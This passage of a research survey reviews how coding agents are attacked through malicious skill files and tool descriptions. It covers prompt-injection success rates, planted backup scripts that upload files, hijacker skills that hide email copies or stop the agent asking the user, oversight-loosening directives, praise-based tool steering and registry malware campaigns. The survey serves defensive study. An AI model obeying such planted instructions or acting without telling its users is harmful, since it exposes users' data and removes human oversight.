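| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 8.3% | *MMSkillRisk* |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Code | 36.1% | *MMSkillRisk* |
| Kimi K2.6 | Codex | 32.4% | *MMSkillRisk* |
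| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 13.0% | *MMSkillRisk* |
| Kimi K3 | Codex | 14.8% | *MMSkillRisk* |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Claude Code | 21.3% | *MMSkillRisk* |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Codex | 13.0% | *MMSkillRisk* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 42.6% | *MMSkillRisk* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 59.3% | *MMSkillRisk* |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 44.7% within two tries | Hao and colleagues |

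The nine *MMSkillRisk* results can be compared directly, unlike rates from different studies, because every model faced the same cases. On average, models followed the malicious instructions in 26.7% of cases, but the rate varied widely. It was 8.3% for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and 59.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from July. Kimi K3 was much more resistant than the older K2.6 in both Codex and Claude Code. The effect of the application varied by model. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was more resistant in Codex than in Claude Code, while Kimi K3 was slightly less resistant in Codex. When the researchers moved the instructions from the skill's text into its images, the average rose to 43.1%.

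The attack success rate for Sonnet 5.5, 44.7%, is higher than the figures for Sonnet 4.5, but it comes from a stronger attack and counts any attack that worked at least once in two attempts. The rate for a single attempt must be between about 22% and 45%. Sonnet 5.5 inspected the added code in 51.6% of runs and expressed suspicion in 50.4%. In one test, the user wanted a calendar event. Sonnet 5.5 created it, read the maintenance script that the skill's instructions said to run, saw that the script would delete an unrelated file, and refused to run it.

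Hao and colleagues then tried an attack designed to fit in better with the user's work. It succeeded within two tries in 71.8% of cases, and the model expressed suspicion in 6.0% of runs. On a larger set of SKILL-INJECT tasks, the same attack caused the intended harm in 71.0% of cases with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 77.9% with Claude Haiku 5.5, 85.8% with GPT-6 Luna and 96.0% with DeepSeek Pro. The researchers did not adjust the attack to any of these recent models.

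Under the SKILL-INJECT-style attack, Sonnet 5.5 completed the user's task within two tries in 99.4% of cases, so the user would rarely notice the attack. A completed task is not evidence that the skill had no other effect.

Other attacks show how much success rates depend on the attacker's effort. *SkillSecurer* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) lists results from several attack studies. One attack, POISE, succeeded in 89% of tests on 25 SKILL-INJECT tasks with GPT-5.2, which had obeyed 30.2% of contextual injections in the original benchmark. On 27 tasks from a different collection, POISE succeeded in only 16% of tests. Another attack, SkillJect, had success rates of 34% to 57% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, while an adapted version in Hao and colleagues' study reached 12.9% against Sonnet 5.5. The newer model may be more resistant, but the adapted attack also had no feedback from the real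 tests, which would have weakened it against any model.

### What counts as a success

The measured success rate of an attack can change completely with the criterion for success. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) tested skill files written by language models on two coding agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code. The main criterion was whether the agent declared that it would run the planted command, and 96.1% of the attacks on Gemini CLI met it. The researchers also looked for independent evidence that the command had run, and found it in one of 5,629 runs across both agents.

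A declared intention is a warning sign, and the independent check may have missed some executions. But a reader who saw only the 96.1% would conclude that nearly every attack caused harm. Hao and colleagues' figures are easier to interpret because they inspected the files and mock services afterwards. SKILL-INJECT's figures fall between the two in ease of interpretation, because a language model decides whether an attack succeeded but can check the command log.

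### What system cards say about skills

Attack success rates for prompt injection are much lower in system cards, the reports AI companies publish on safety tests of new models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Its breakdown covers coding, computer use and browser use, but has no separate section on skill files.

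According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, instructions hidden in material that the agent processes, such as emails, web pages and tool responses, succeeded in 3.77% of OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. In *MMSkillRisk*, instructions written in SKILL.md succeeded in 59.3% of cases with the same model. The attacks differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of skills alone, but using the lower figure to estimate the success rate for skills would have produced a serious underestimate.

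*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) found that models that resisted all 140 handmade attacks in a browser still failed often when malicious instructions were in handwritten coding skills. The study tested the skills on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with routine requests, such as committing and pushing recent changes. It does not address how common malicious skills are in public.

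A likely reason is that an agent loses nothing by ignoring commands in a web page, but has to follow a skill's instructions to use the skill.

### Will larger models or filters solve the problem?

Schmotz and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor simple input filters will solve the problem. In their results, larger models were not consistently more resistant. The small Haiku 4.5 followed malicious instructions least often among the Claude models, but among the Gemini 3 models the larger Pro did better than Flash. Later studies broadly support their conclusion, since some recent models still follow malicious instructions in about half of cases or more. But the low rates for Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 suggest that developers can make models considerably more resistant. No study here shows that this resistance holds when attackers adapt to the model.

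Fujinuma and colleagues filter skills by placing a second model, which they call a guardian, between the skill and the agent. In one version, the guardian rewrites every skill before the session. In the other, it answers the agent's requests for skill files during the session and leaves out anything that looks malicious. The guardian and the agent always used the same underlying model.

| Model | No guardian | Rewritten beforehand | Filtered during the session |
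|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.5% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Both versions worked far better than a warning. The same model that often obeyed an injection while doing a task could usually recognise it when its only job was to read the file. Task completion changed modestly, rising slightly for Sonnet 4.5 and falling by 4 to 7 percentage points for the other two models. The rewriting was crude, however. It merged the content of all 150 supporting text files into the main files and deleted the originals, and the presentation skill lost about half its content.

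Rewording the malicious instructions made the filters less effective. On 43 cases chosen for being especially vulnerable, it raised the attack success rate without a guardian from 55.8% to 81.4%. With a guardian, the rate was 39.5% when the guardian rewrote skills beforehand and 18.6% when it filtered them during the session. A filter's score on one set of phrasings therefore probably overstates its effectiveness.

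Better models may close much of this gap. Mecca and colleagues' scanner, which uses Claude Sonnet 5, found the planted instruction in all 345 of their controlled tests. This is strong evidence that filters don't generally miss such text, although an attacker who can test against the scanner might evade it more often.

Contextual injections remain difficult even for a filter that finds every suspicious line. Fujinuma and colleagues' guardian receives the skill but not the user's task or any company policy. It can remove the backup instruction, but it can't determine whether the company wanted the backup. Providing a policy does not always help, since several of the models that Schmotz and colleagues used as judges still rejected skills whose actions the policy allowed.

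Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating skills as untrusted by default, giving each one only the access it needs, and requiring context-aware authorisation before any action that affects something outside the agent's environment. For the presentation skill, this would mean blocking the upload until someone who knows the company's servers has approved the address.

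## Instructions that steer the agent or loosen human oversight

Requiring a person to approve an upload only helps if the agent asks for approval, and many skills include instructions not to ask. These instructions are rarely part of an attack, but they still change what the agent does. Three kinds of text can have this effect. Oversight-loosening directives reduce human control, for example by instructing the agent to proceed without approval. Steering text leads the agent to choose a particular software package or service. Promotional descriptions make the agent more likely to call one tool instead of a rival.

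### One phrase under two headings

*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, October 2026) was the first large published study of oversight-loosening directives. It illustrates the problem with a made-up skill, release-helper, which publishes new versions of a program. In this skill, the phrase "without confirmation" loosens or tightens oversight depending on the heading it appears under. A step under "Workflow" tells the agent to push the release tag without confirmation, that is, to send it to the shared repository without asking, while an item under "Never" forbids pushing without confirmation.

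The skill also tells the agent to run a command with an option that skips its questions, which loosens oversight. Elsewhere, a table only explains what such an option does, which does not affect oversight. A keyword search would find all of these lines but could not tell them apart.

### How the researchers labelled the lines

Sanko and Tian started from a collection of SKILL.md files in public GitHub repositories. After removing exact copies, non-English files and files that were not really skills, they had 1,527,281 skills. They split each one into sentences, bullet points, table cells and lines of code, and searched these for 36 patterns, such as "without asking". The search produced 1.37 million candidate lines.

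Their codebook for labelling lines covers four properties. Type is whether the line gives the agent a directive about human oversight, only mentions the subject, or does neither. To decide, the coder considers whether deleting the line would change how much control a human has. Polarity is whether a directive loosens or tightens oversight. Mechanism is the form of oversight it affects. Scope, which applies only to loosening directives, is the condition under which the directive holds, such as during automated tests.

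| Mechanism | Example of loosening | Share of loosening directives | Share of tightening directives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission options | Run a command with its prompts switched off | 33.9% | 2.4% |
| Confirmation | Proceed without asking the user | 27.4% | 46.3% |
| Stopping | Keep going until the work is done | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| Safeguards | Save code changes without the usual checks | 7.1% | 13.8% |
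| Automatic action | Save finished work to the repository automatically | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Transparency | Do not announce each saved change | 4.5% | 11.3% |
| Consequential action | Feel free to push | 3.0% | 20.2% |
| Invocation as approval | Treat the user's command as the go-ahead | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Precedence | These rules override all others | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Sanko labelled or reviewed 2,097 lines by hand. Claude Opus 5.5 independently labelled 1,000 of them, and Sanko settled every disagreement. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They revised the codebook after the first round, and kappa for the basic label (loosening, tightening or neither) rose from 0.67 in that round to 0.82 on the final 400 lines. Kappa for scope rose from 0.17 to 0.85. On the final lines, kappa was 0.92 for polarity and 0.84 for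 mechanism.

These are good scores, but they measure agreement between one model and the only person who labelled the lines. The low first score for scope also suggests that a reviewer without detailed rules would often misjudge whether a directive has limits.

The researchers then trained a detector on the labelled lines and used it to classify all the candidates. On the final 400 lines, which were held out from training, it found 61% of the loosening directives with 70% precision.

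### One skill in seventeen

The detector flagged at least one loosening directive in 5.8% of the skills (about 88,000) and at least one tightening directive in 16.9%. In the hand-labelled sample, 13.3% of candidate lines loosened oversight and 36.4% tightened it.

The true number of affected skills is probably higher, because the detector misses more loosening directives than the number of lines it wrongly flags, and it only examined lines that the search patterns had found. From a separate check of 250 skills, the researchers estimated that the patterns catch 32% of loosening directives, with a wide uncertainty range (14% to 75%).

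Most directives that loosen human oversight (70.1%) are unconditional. Skipping prompts may be harmless in an automated test, where nobody is present to answer them, but an unconditional directive also applies when the agent is working on a company's live systems.

Loosening is also more common in skills that can do more damage. Among skills with similar amounts of text about oversight, those that run shell commands, install packages or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening directive. This was not offset by more tightening. About 12,500 skills combined loosening with administrator rights, destructive commands or running a downloaded script directly.

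### A few skills account for much of the spread

To see how directives that loosen human oversight spread, Sanko and Tian grouped nearly identical skills into families. Of the families that contain these directives, 2.4% account for half of all skill copies that include them. The wording is even more concentrated, with 960 of the 86,048 distinct loosening lines making up half of all occurrences.

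People who edit a copied skill seldom change its directives about oversight, which matched the earliest version in 93.4% of edited copies. Skills with a directive that loosens oversight are not copied more often than others. They make up 5.8% of skills when each distinct skill is counted once and 5.4% when every copy is counted.

Correcting the 100 families with the most loosening would reach almost a quarter of the affected copies, so the problem is easier to tackle than the total suggests. The most-copied lines also deserve attention because their loosening directives more often tell the agent to act without informing the user. Weighted by the number of files they appear in, 22.6% of the loosening directives in the 500 most-copied candidate lines did so, compared with 4.5% in the general sample. A user who receives no report has little chance of noticing that the agent has skipped a check.

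### What scanners catch

The researchers tested two open-source scanners, Cisco's skill-scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, on the 400 final lines, 61 of which loosened oversight. Each scanner ran once with rules alone and once with help from the language model GPT-5.4. The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 their own codebook, so that it judged a line's effect on oversight rather than whether a skill was malicious.

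| Method | Recall | Precision | Share of flags on tightening directives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, rules only | 2% | 14% | 29% |
| Cisco with GPT-5.4 | 15% | 39% | 13% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 21% | 21% | 29% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 46% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 with the codebook | 61% | 71% | 4% |

The scanners caught at most 46% of the loosening directives, with precision below 40%. Many of their flags were on lines that protect the user; one SkillSpector rule, for example, flags an instruction not to approve actions automatically. With GPT-5.4, SkillSpector flagged 90% of the skills whose test line loosened oversight, but also 79% of those whose line tightened it and 85% of those whose line did neither. An auditor could therefore learn very little from a flag on a whole skill.

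Sanko and Tian conclude that the scanners are limited by the question they put to the model, not by the model. The results mostly support this, but the comparison favours the codebook. GPT-5.4 judged lines that the search patterns had already picked out, while the scanners had to search whole files for problems they were not designed to find. The gap in recall is also uncertain because there were only 61 loosening directives, and the 95% intervals are 34% to 58% for SkillSpector and 48% to 72% for the codebook. The gap in precision is much clearer. Adding a question about oversight to a scanner that already uses a model would take little extra work and seems worth doing.

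### Convenience and the value of a human check

Sanko and Tian regard directives that loosen oversight as a convenience rather than an attack. They saw no sign that skill authors intended harm, and the directives are most common in skills that run commands or install packages, where waiting for a person is presumably most tedious. Some directives may remove very little oversight, because about a third only affect prompts and permissions in command-line programs, and the agent might have answered many of those prompts itself.

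Human approval is often a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that people approve 97% of approval prompts, and announced that an automated check of each action would replace most of these prompts for many users. In the company's experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6% rejected it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

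Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, also found inattention. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

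Removing a weak check can still do harm if nothing replaces it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts, and in 31 the prompts gave too little information for the user to make a sensible decision. These reports can't be used to estimate how often unsupervised work goes wrong, because people don't usually report sessions that go well.

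An instruction that loosens oversight also weakens defences against mistakes and attacks unrelated to the skill, even if the skill's author is honest. An agent told not to ask for confirmation will not ask before acting on a misread request or on a malicious instruction from a web page.

How much a directive matters depends on which check it removes. Text in a skill can't turn off a permission prompt that the application enforces, but it can instruct the agent to use options that avoid the prompt. It can also remove checks that exist only because of another instruction. Before Anthropic's change, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts turned off. In such sessions, a written instruction to ask first may be the only thing that makes the agent pause.

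Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A skill that tells the agent to start without showing its plan therefore probably removes more scrutiny than one that tells it to skip a routine permission request.

Sanko and Tian recommend reviewing a flagged directive rather than treating the flag as a verdict. They also suggest that skill authors add a condition, such as letting the agent skip prompts only in automated test runs, which would keep most of the convenience. However, the study measured what skills contain, not how agents behave, so it does not show whether agents would respect the condition.

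### How wording shifts the choice of tool

Liu, Hsu and colleagues found in *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) that a malicious skill can make a coding agent more likely to use a software package the attacker controls. They call this dependency steering. Even ordinary advertising language in a tool description can change an agent's choices.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models a request and two identical tools, and edited the description of one. They used 258 requests and presented the tools in both orders, because models tend to choose whichever tool comes first. The table shows the ratio of correct uses of the edited tool to correct uses of the original for each model.

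| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective tool, to be called whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Example of use | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Claim that OpenAI trusts the tool | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Claim of over 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| All of these, in a longer description | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The single sentence with the largest effect both praised the tool and told the agent to call it, so the effect could have come from either part. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested praise alone. It paired tools that could do the same job and added phrases with no checkable content to one of them, such as a claim to be world-class or popular with developers. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

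Four kinds of praise together raised the rate at which GPT-5.4-nano chose the tool from 53% to 96%, and GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 47% to 90%. A checkable specification, such as a weather forecast's resolution, had about the same effect as a single superlative. In three subject areas that Wang had held back for a final test, the combined praise raised the rate by 35 and 31 percentage points. These results cover only two small models and are provisional, because independent raters had not yet confirmed that the phrases contain no factual claims.

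Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that could not do the job. In one test with a 300 MB file, the praised tool accepted files of up to 5 MB, while the other accepted up to 2 GB. GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsuitable tool in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. Across all tasks with a numerical limit, praise raised such errors from 16% to 51% for nano and from 0% to 21% for mini. Neither model chose a tool that didn't cover the required region or language. Praise seems to matter most when the model has to compare numbers, especially in different units.

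Changes that add no promotional language can also shift which tool a model chooses. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five models from different companies on five tasks, changing one part of a tool's definition at a time. Changes to the input fields had the largest effect. With two otherwise identical email tools, renaming one tool's "to" field to "recipient_id" reduced that tool's share of choices to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it to "receiver" left the share at 35% to 51%. Models probably avoided "recipient_id" because it suggests an identification number, while the request contained an email address.

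Models also used tools more when the descriptions explained their inputs or results. Of 30 comparisons, 21 showed a clear effect, always in favour of the fuller description. Position also mattered. When two order-placing tools differed only in name, all five models chose the one listed first in at least 92% of trials. However, when a request required sending a copy to another recipient and only one tool had a field for it, every model chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second.

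*BiasBusters* (2025) likewise found that models favour some tools over equivalent ones. The best predictor of how often models chose a tool was how closely its description resembled the user's request.

### Where persuasion becomes an attack

The model's choice of tool determines whose code runs and who receives the user's data, so a malicious developer has good reason to write an attractive description. *MCP-38* (2026), a classification of threats to MCP systems, therefore treats phrases such as "recommended", "most secure" and "fastest" as examples of a preference manipulation attack, a standard that would also cover much ordinary marketing.

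Honest developers also have an incentive to praise their own tools in the descriptions. Wang points out that each provider does better by adding praise, whatever its rivals do, although the advantage disappears once everyone does it. Promotional wording alone is therefore weak evidence of malice.

It makes more sense to judge each sentence in a tool description by what it contributes than by whether it affects the model's choice, because clear documentation affects that choice too. An accurate statement of a tool's function or limits helps the model choose well. Praise that nobody can check adds nothing, and an auditor can remove it without deciding whether the developer meant harm. A false claim about a tool's limits is deceptive, but finding it requires testing the tool or reading its code. An instruction to prefer this tool or avoid others interferes with the user's choice and is good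 grounds for rejection.

The two largest vendors' directories already have rules of this kind. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit text that manipulates how the model selects other plugins, unverifiable claims, and tool names such as "best" or "pick_me". Anthropic's review criteria for MCP connectors list product promotion among the prompt-injection patterns that lead to rejection. The Anthropic Software Directory Policy, which also covers skills, requires narrow descriptions that match what the software does and prohibits hidden instructions and interference with other tools.

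A registry can also limit the effect of promotional text without judging it. In Wang's study, listing capabilities and limits in separate fields and omitting the sales text raised GPT-5.4-nano's rate of correct choices on numerical limits from 49% to 88%. Measures that left the text in place were less reliable. In exploratory tests, a "Sponsored" label lowered the rate at which four of five models chose promoted tools by 26 to 34 percentage points, while a warning in the system prompt clearly affected only one model.

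Both companies' rules are less specific about instructions that loosen human oversight. They prohibit attempts to override or evade the platform's safeguards, but do not explicitly address an ordinary line that tells the agent to continue without asking, so a reviewer could reasonably accept a skill that contains one.

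## What has been found in public registries

Since late 2025, researchers have examined large collections of skills from the big community registries, which require no security review. The share they report as dangerous ranges from 0.16% to more than a third, largely because they counted different things.

A vulnerable skill has a weakness that an attacker could exploit, even if its author meant well. A suspicious skill contains something often found in malicious skills. A skill is confirmed as malicious when there is evidence that its author intended harm. Suppose a skill reads the user's access key for a weather service and sends it over the internet. If the key goes to the weather service, the skill is working as it should. If the skill also writes the key to a log that other people can read, it is vulnerable, and if it sends the key to its author, it is stealing the key. A rule that searches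 for code that sends keys will flag the skill in all three cases.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

*Do Not Mention This to the User* provides the most careful large count. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 25,187 skills from skills.rest and 73,193 from skillsmp.com, two community sites that index public GitHub repositories. They defined a skill as malicious if it did something harmful, such as collecting passwords without permission, and its construction indicated intentional abuse rather than a mistake.

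The first step was a screening for 14 patterns. Rules searched the scripts for patterns such as reading access keys, sending data to outside servers, or downloading and running other programs. Such rules work poorly on free text, so GPT-5.2 also read the SKILL.md files for instructions that override the user's, conceal something or push the agent towards unsafe actions. The screening flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4% of those screened.

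The researchers then ran each flagged skill in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, recording its network traffic and file access. They tried each skill several times with different inputs and a 60-second limit. In 762 cases they saw at least one warning sign, such as a connection to a server that the skill's documentation did not mention.

Two of the researchers independently examined the logs and code of all 762 skills. They confirmed a skill only if both rated it as at least probably malicious, which left 157. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools that handle sensitive material, such as password managers and programs for security testing. The registries' maintainers later removed all 157. Liu and colleagues treat the removals as independent support for their verdicts, but the support is fairly weak because a maintainer has little reason to keep a skill that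 researchers have reported as malware.

### How many the study missed

The true share of malicious skills is probably higher than the confirmed 0.16%. The researchers ran almost none of the 94,093 skills that the first screening did not flag, so the number it missed is unknown. They ran only a random sample of 150, as harmless examples for testing their method, and replaced 12 of these because the two reviewers disagreed about them. Even 150 clean skills could not rule out a malicious rate of about 2% among the unflagged ones, or nearly 1,900 skills.

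The study may also have missed malicious skills among the 4,130 that it flagged but did not confirm. The researchers reviewed 413 of these by hand and judged that 1.9% were real attacks that needed more than one session to work. At that rate, about 78 of the 4,130 would be malicious. Another 4.9% of the sample were legitimate security tools. The remaining 93.2% contained code or instructions that would run only under conditions that did not arise in the 60-second test.

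It seems safest to treat this last group of skills as unresolved. The paper's appendix calls them dormant malware. If that is right, there were about 3,850 more malicious skills, and the overall rate was about 4%. But the paper also describes as benign most of the 605 skills that showed warning signs and failed the final review, which does not fit well with a candidate pool made up almost entirely of malware. Legitimate software often contains conditions too, such as a check for whether it is running on a live server.

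### Thieves, hijackers and one busy publisher

Liu and colleagues sort most of the confirmed skills into two groups. The 110 "data thieves" download and run code from an outside server, usually to collect keys and passwords. The 16 "agent hijackers" try to override the agent's other instructions. No skill in either group does both. One hijacker, an email skill, told the agent to send a hidden copy of certain messages to an outside address without telling the user. Another barred the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. A third was presented as a safety feature that would make the agent more truthful.

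Eight skills used both techniques and 23 used neither. Some of the 23 attacked the agent's own software. One redirected everything the agent sent to its language model through the attacker's server.

A single publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%), each imitating a different brand, in industries from finance to healthcare. All 85 shared 26 identical lines, including a claim that the skill never transmitted the user's credentials. Nearly all of them downloaded and ran outside code, so this publisher produced at least two-thirds of the data thieves. The statistical contrast between the two groups is therefore less general than it looks, because dozens of near-copies are not independent observations. Without this publisher, the confirmed rate falls to 0.07%.

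Another confirmed skill was a copy of a legitimate presentation skill with three added lines that had the agent run a supposed backup script, which uploaded the user's files. This is almost exactly the attack in SKILL-INJECT. The skill's name included the word "Injected", so it may have been a demonstration rather than an attempted theft. A behavioural test can't distinguish the two, and if the receiving server was real, a demonstration would be just as harmful to someone who installed it.

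### Risky patterns are far more common

A month before that collection, some of the same researchers had gathered 42,447 skills from the same two registries. They removed duplicates, very short files, non-English skills and 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, which left 31,132. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of these.

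The researchers used "vulnerability" for malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, and they state that their detector cannot reliably distinguish between these. One of the patterns is not specifying an exact version of the outside software that a skill uses, which is poor practice but not evidence of intent to harm. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because they are meant to contain code that looks like an attack. On 200 skills labelled by hand, the detector had a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 82.5%, so it was reasonably good at finding these patterns, but these figures do not measure how well it identifies malice.

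The paper also reports that 5.2% of skills, or about 1,600, contained high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". The later study confirmed only 157 malicious skills in a collection three times as large, a rate more than 30 times lower. Malicious skills that the later study missed could explain part of the gap. But the earlier researchers had assigned a severity to each pattern in advance, so a skill could receive the highest rating without anyone considering the skill's purpose. The 5.2% is better understood as the share of skills that deserve a closer look.

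The security company Snyk used language models and fixed rules to scan 3,984 skills from ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Report*). The scanner reported a critical problem in 13.4% of the skills and a less serious one in 36.8%. The less serious problems included reading web pages or other third-party content (17.7% of skills) and having access to money (8.7%). Both abilities expose the user to risk, but many people install skills to get them.

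The Snyk researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills, or 1.9%, by hand. This is a minimum, because they did not have time to review everything the scanner had flagged. They counted copies of a skill separately if different accounts had published them.

There is less evidence on MCP servers. *Agent Skills in the Wild* cites an early study that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%.

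### Two campaigns

Snyk's scan took place during an attack on ClawHub. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and can execute commands, change files and use the network, which makes its users attractive targets. According to OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot Skills Ganked Your Crypto*, attackers published 28 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January 2026 and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools and delivered malware that stole wallet keys, exchange keys and browser passwords. All the skills used the same control server.

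The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign (Underhill, 2026, *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*). By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious skills had reached 824, according to an update to Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting*. The new finds included fake security scanners.

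VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes how such a skill worked. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs, had found 314 malicious skills from one ClawHub account. One was presented as a source of financial data. Its package contained almost no code, and no antivirus program flagged it. Its instructions said the user first had to download and run another program. On a Mac, that program was a version of Atomic Stealer, well-known malware that steals passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack could work whether a person or an agent followed the setup steps.

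A July 2026 campaign, reconstructed in Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, used far fewer skills but reached more installations. On 2 July, an attacker copied the code repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published the copy under a nearly identical name. The copied skills were still harmless when they appeared on skills.sh, a registry run by Vercel, on 5 July. On 11 July, the attacker added malicious installation instructions, and the skills ranked eighth on the registry's trending list that day.

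The new instructions told the agent to fetch and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords and keys. They were in a separate installation guide, which the agent would open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. So someone who read only the main skill file would have seen a description of ordinary work.

By 2 August, the registry showed more than 1.7 million installations of these skills. That figure combines installations of several related skills and can count the same user many times, so Zenity does not know how many people were affected. Vercel and GitHub removed everything within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

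The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Other researchers spotted one package within an hour and the other in less than two hours, whereas the skills remained available for three weeks after they turned malicious. This is a single case, but it suggests that skill registries do not yet get the constant outside scrutiny that older software registries do.

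Popularity is weak evidence of safety either way. The Snyk researchers found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh in February, but they warned that attackers can inflate download counts. In August, Zenity (2026) announced that it had found dozens of malicious skills, one of which had more than 250,000 installations and had reached the top 150 of a major registry. Zenity was launching a scanning service at the time, and it did not say in the announcement how many skills it had examined, so the share that were malicious is unknown.

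### Why the rates differ so much

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports that 6,637 of 35,878 skills submitted to the service were malicious. The security company ESET analysed about 900,000 skills and classed around 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

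| What was counted | Source | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less serious problems | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 36.8% |
| Any risky pattern | *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | 26.1% |
| Critical problems | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 13.4% |
| High-severity patterns | *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | 5.2% |
| Suspicious, before any trial run | Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 4.4% |
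| Suspicious | ESET | About 900,000 | 2.8% |
| Malicious, among submitted skills | VirusTotal | 35,878 | 18.5% |
| Malicious, early February | Koi | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Malicious, mid-February | Koi | Over 10,700 | About 8% |
| Malicious, confirmed by hand | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Malicious | ESET | About 900,000 | 0.3% |
| Malicious, confirmed by trial run and two reviewers | Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 0.16% |

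Much of the variation in reported rates comes from differences in what was counted. In the same set of skills, the Snyk researchers found exposure to risk in 36.8%, critical warnings in 13.4% and confirmed malice in 1.9%. Liu and colleagues' rate fell from 4.4% to 0.16% once they required evidence from a trial run and agreement between two people.

Two companies that examined ClawHub in the same week reported different numbers of malicious skills, 341 and 76, because they used different standards of proof. Snyk's count of 76 includes only the skills its researchers had time to confirm.

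The rate a survey finds also depends on which skills it examines. VirusTotal's collection contains only skills that people submitted, and they have more reason to submit files they already distrust, so 18.5% is not an estimate for any registry. ClawHub's rate was high because attackers were flooding it at the time. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an even higher figure from Bitdefender, about 17% of the OpenClaw skills that Bitdefender analysed in the platform's first few weeks. Surveys also count only skills that are still online, so a registry looks safer after its maintainers remove malware that others reported.

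A single prolific attacker can account for most of the malicious skills found in a registry. Without the main campaign, Koi's count of malicious skills on ClawHub falls from 341 to 6, and the rate falls from 11.9% to about 0.2%. That is close to ESET's 0.3% and Liu and colleagues' 0.16%. A few malicious skills per thousand is therefore a reasonable minimum for a large registry without such a campaign. All three counts omit any malicious skills the researchers failed to detect.

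Even this estimate may become outdated, since Liu and colleagues found 12.6 times as many skills when they repeated their collection later in 2026. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, reports scanner results for 67,453 ClawHub skills but deliberately does not estimate what share were malicious. The rate is also of limited help to users because the danger depends on which skills people install. For example, the few copied Paperclip skills may have reached more computers than hundreds of obscure ones.

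### How much of the harm is in the prose

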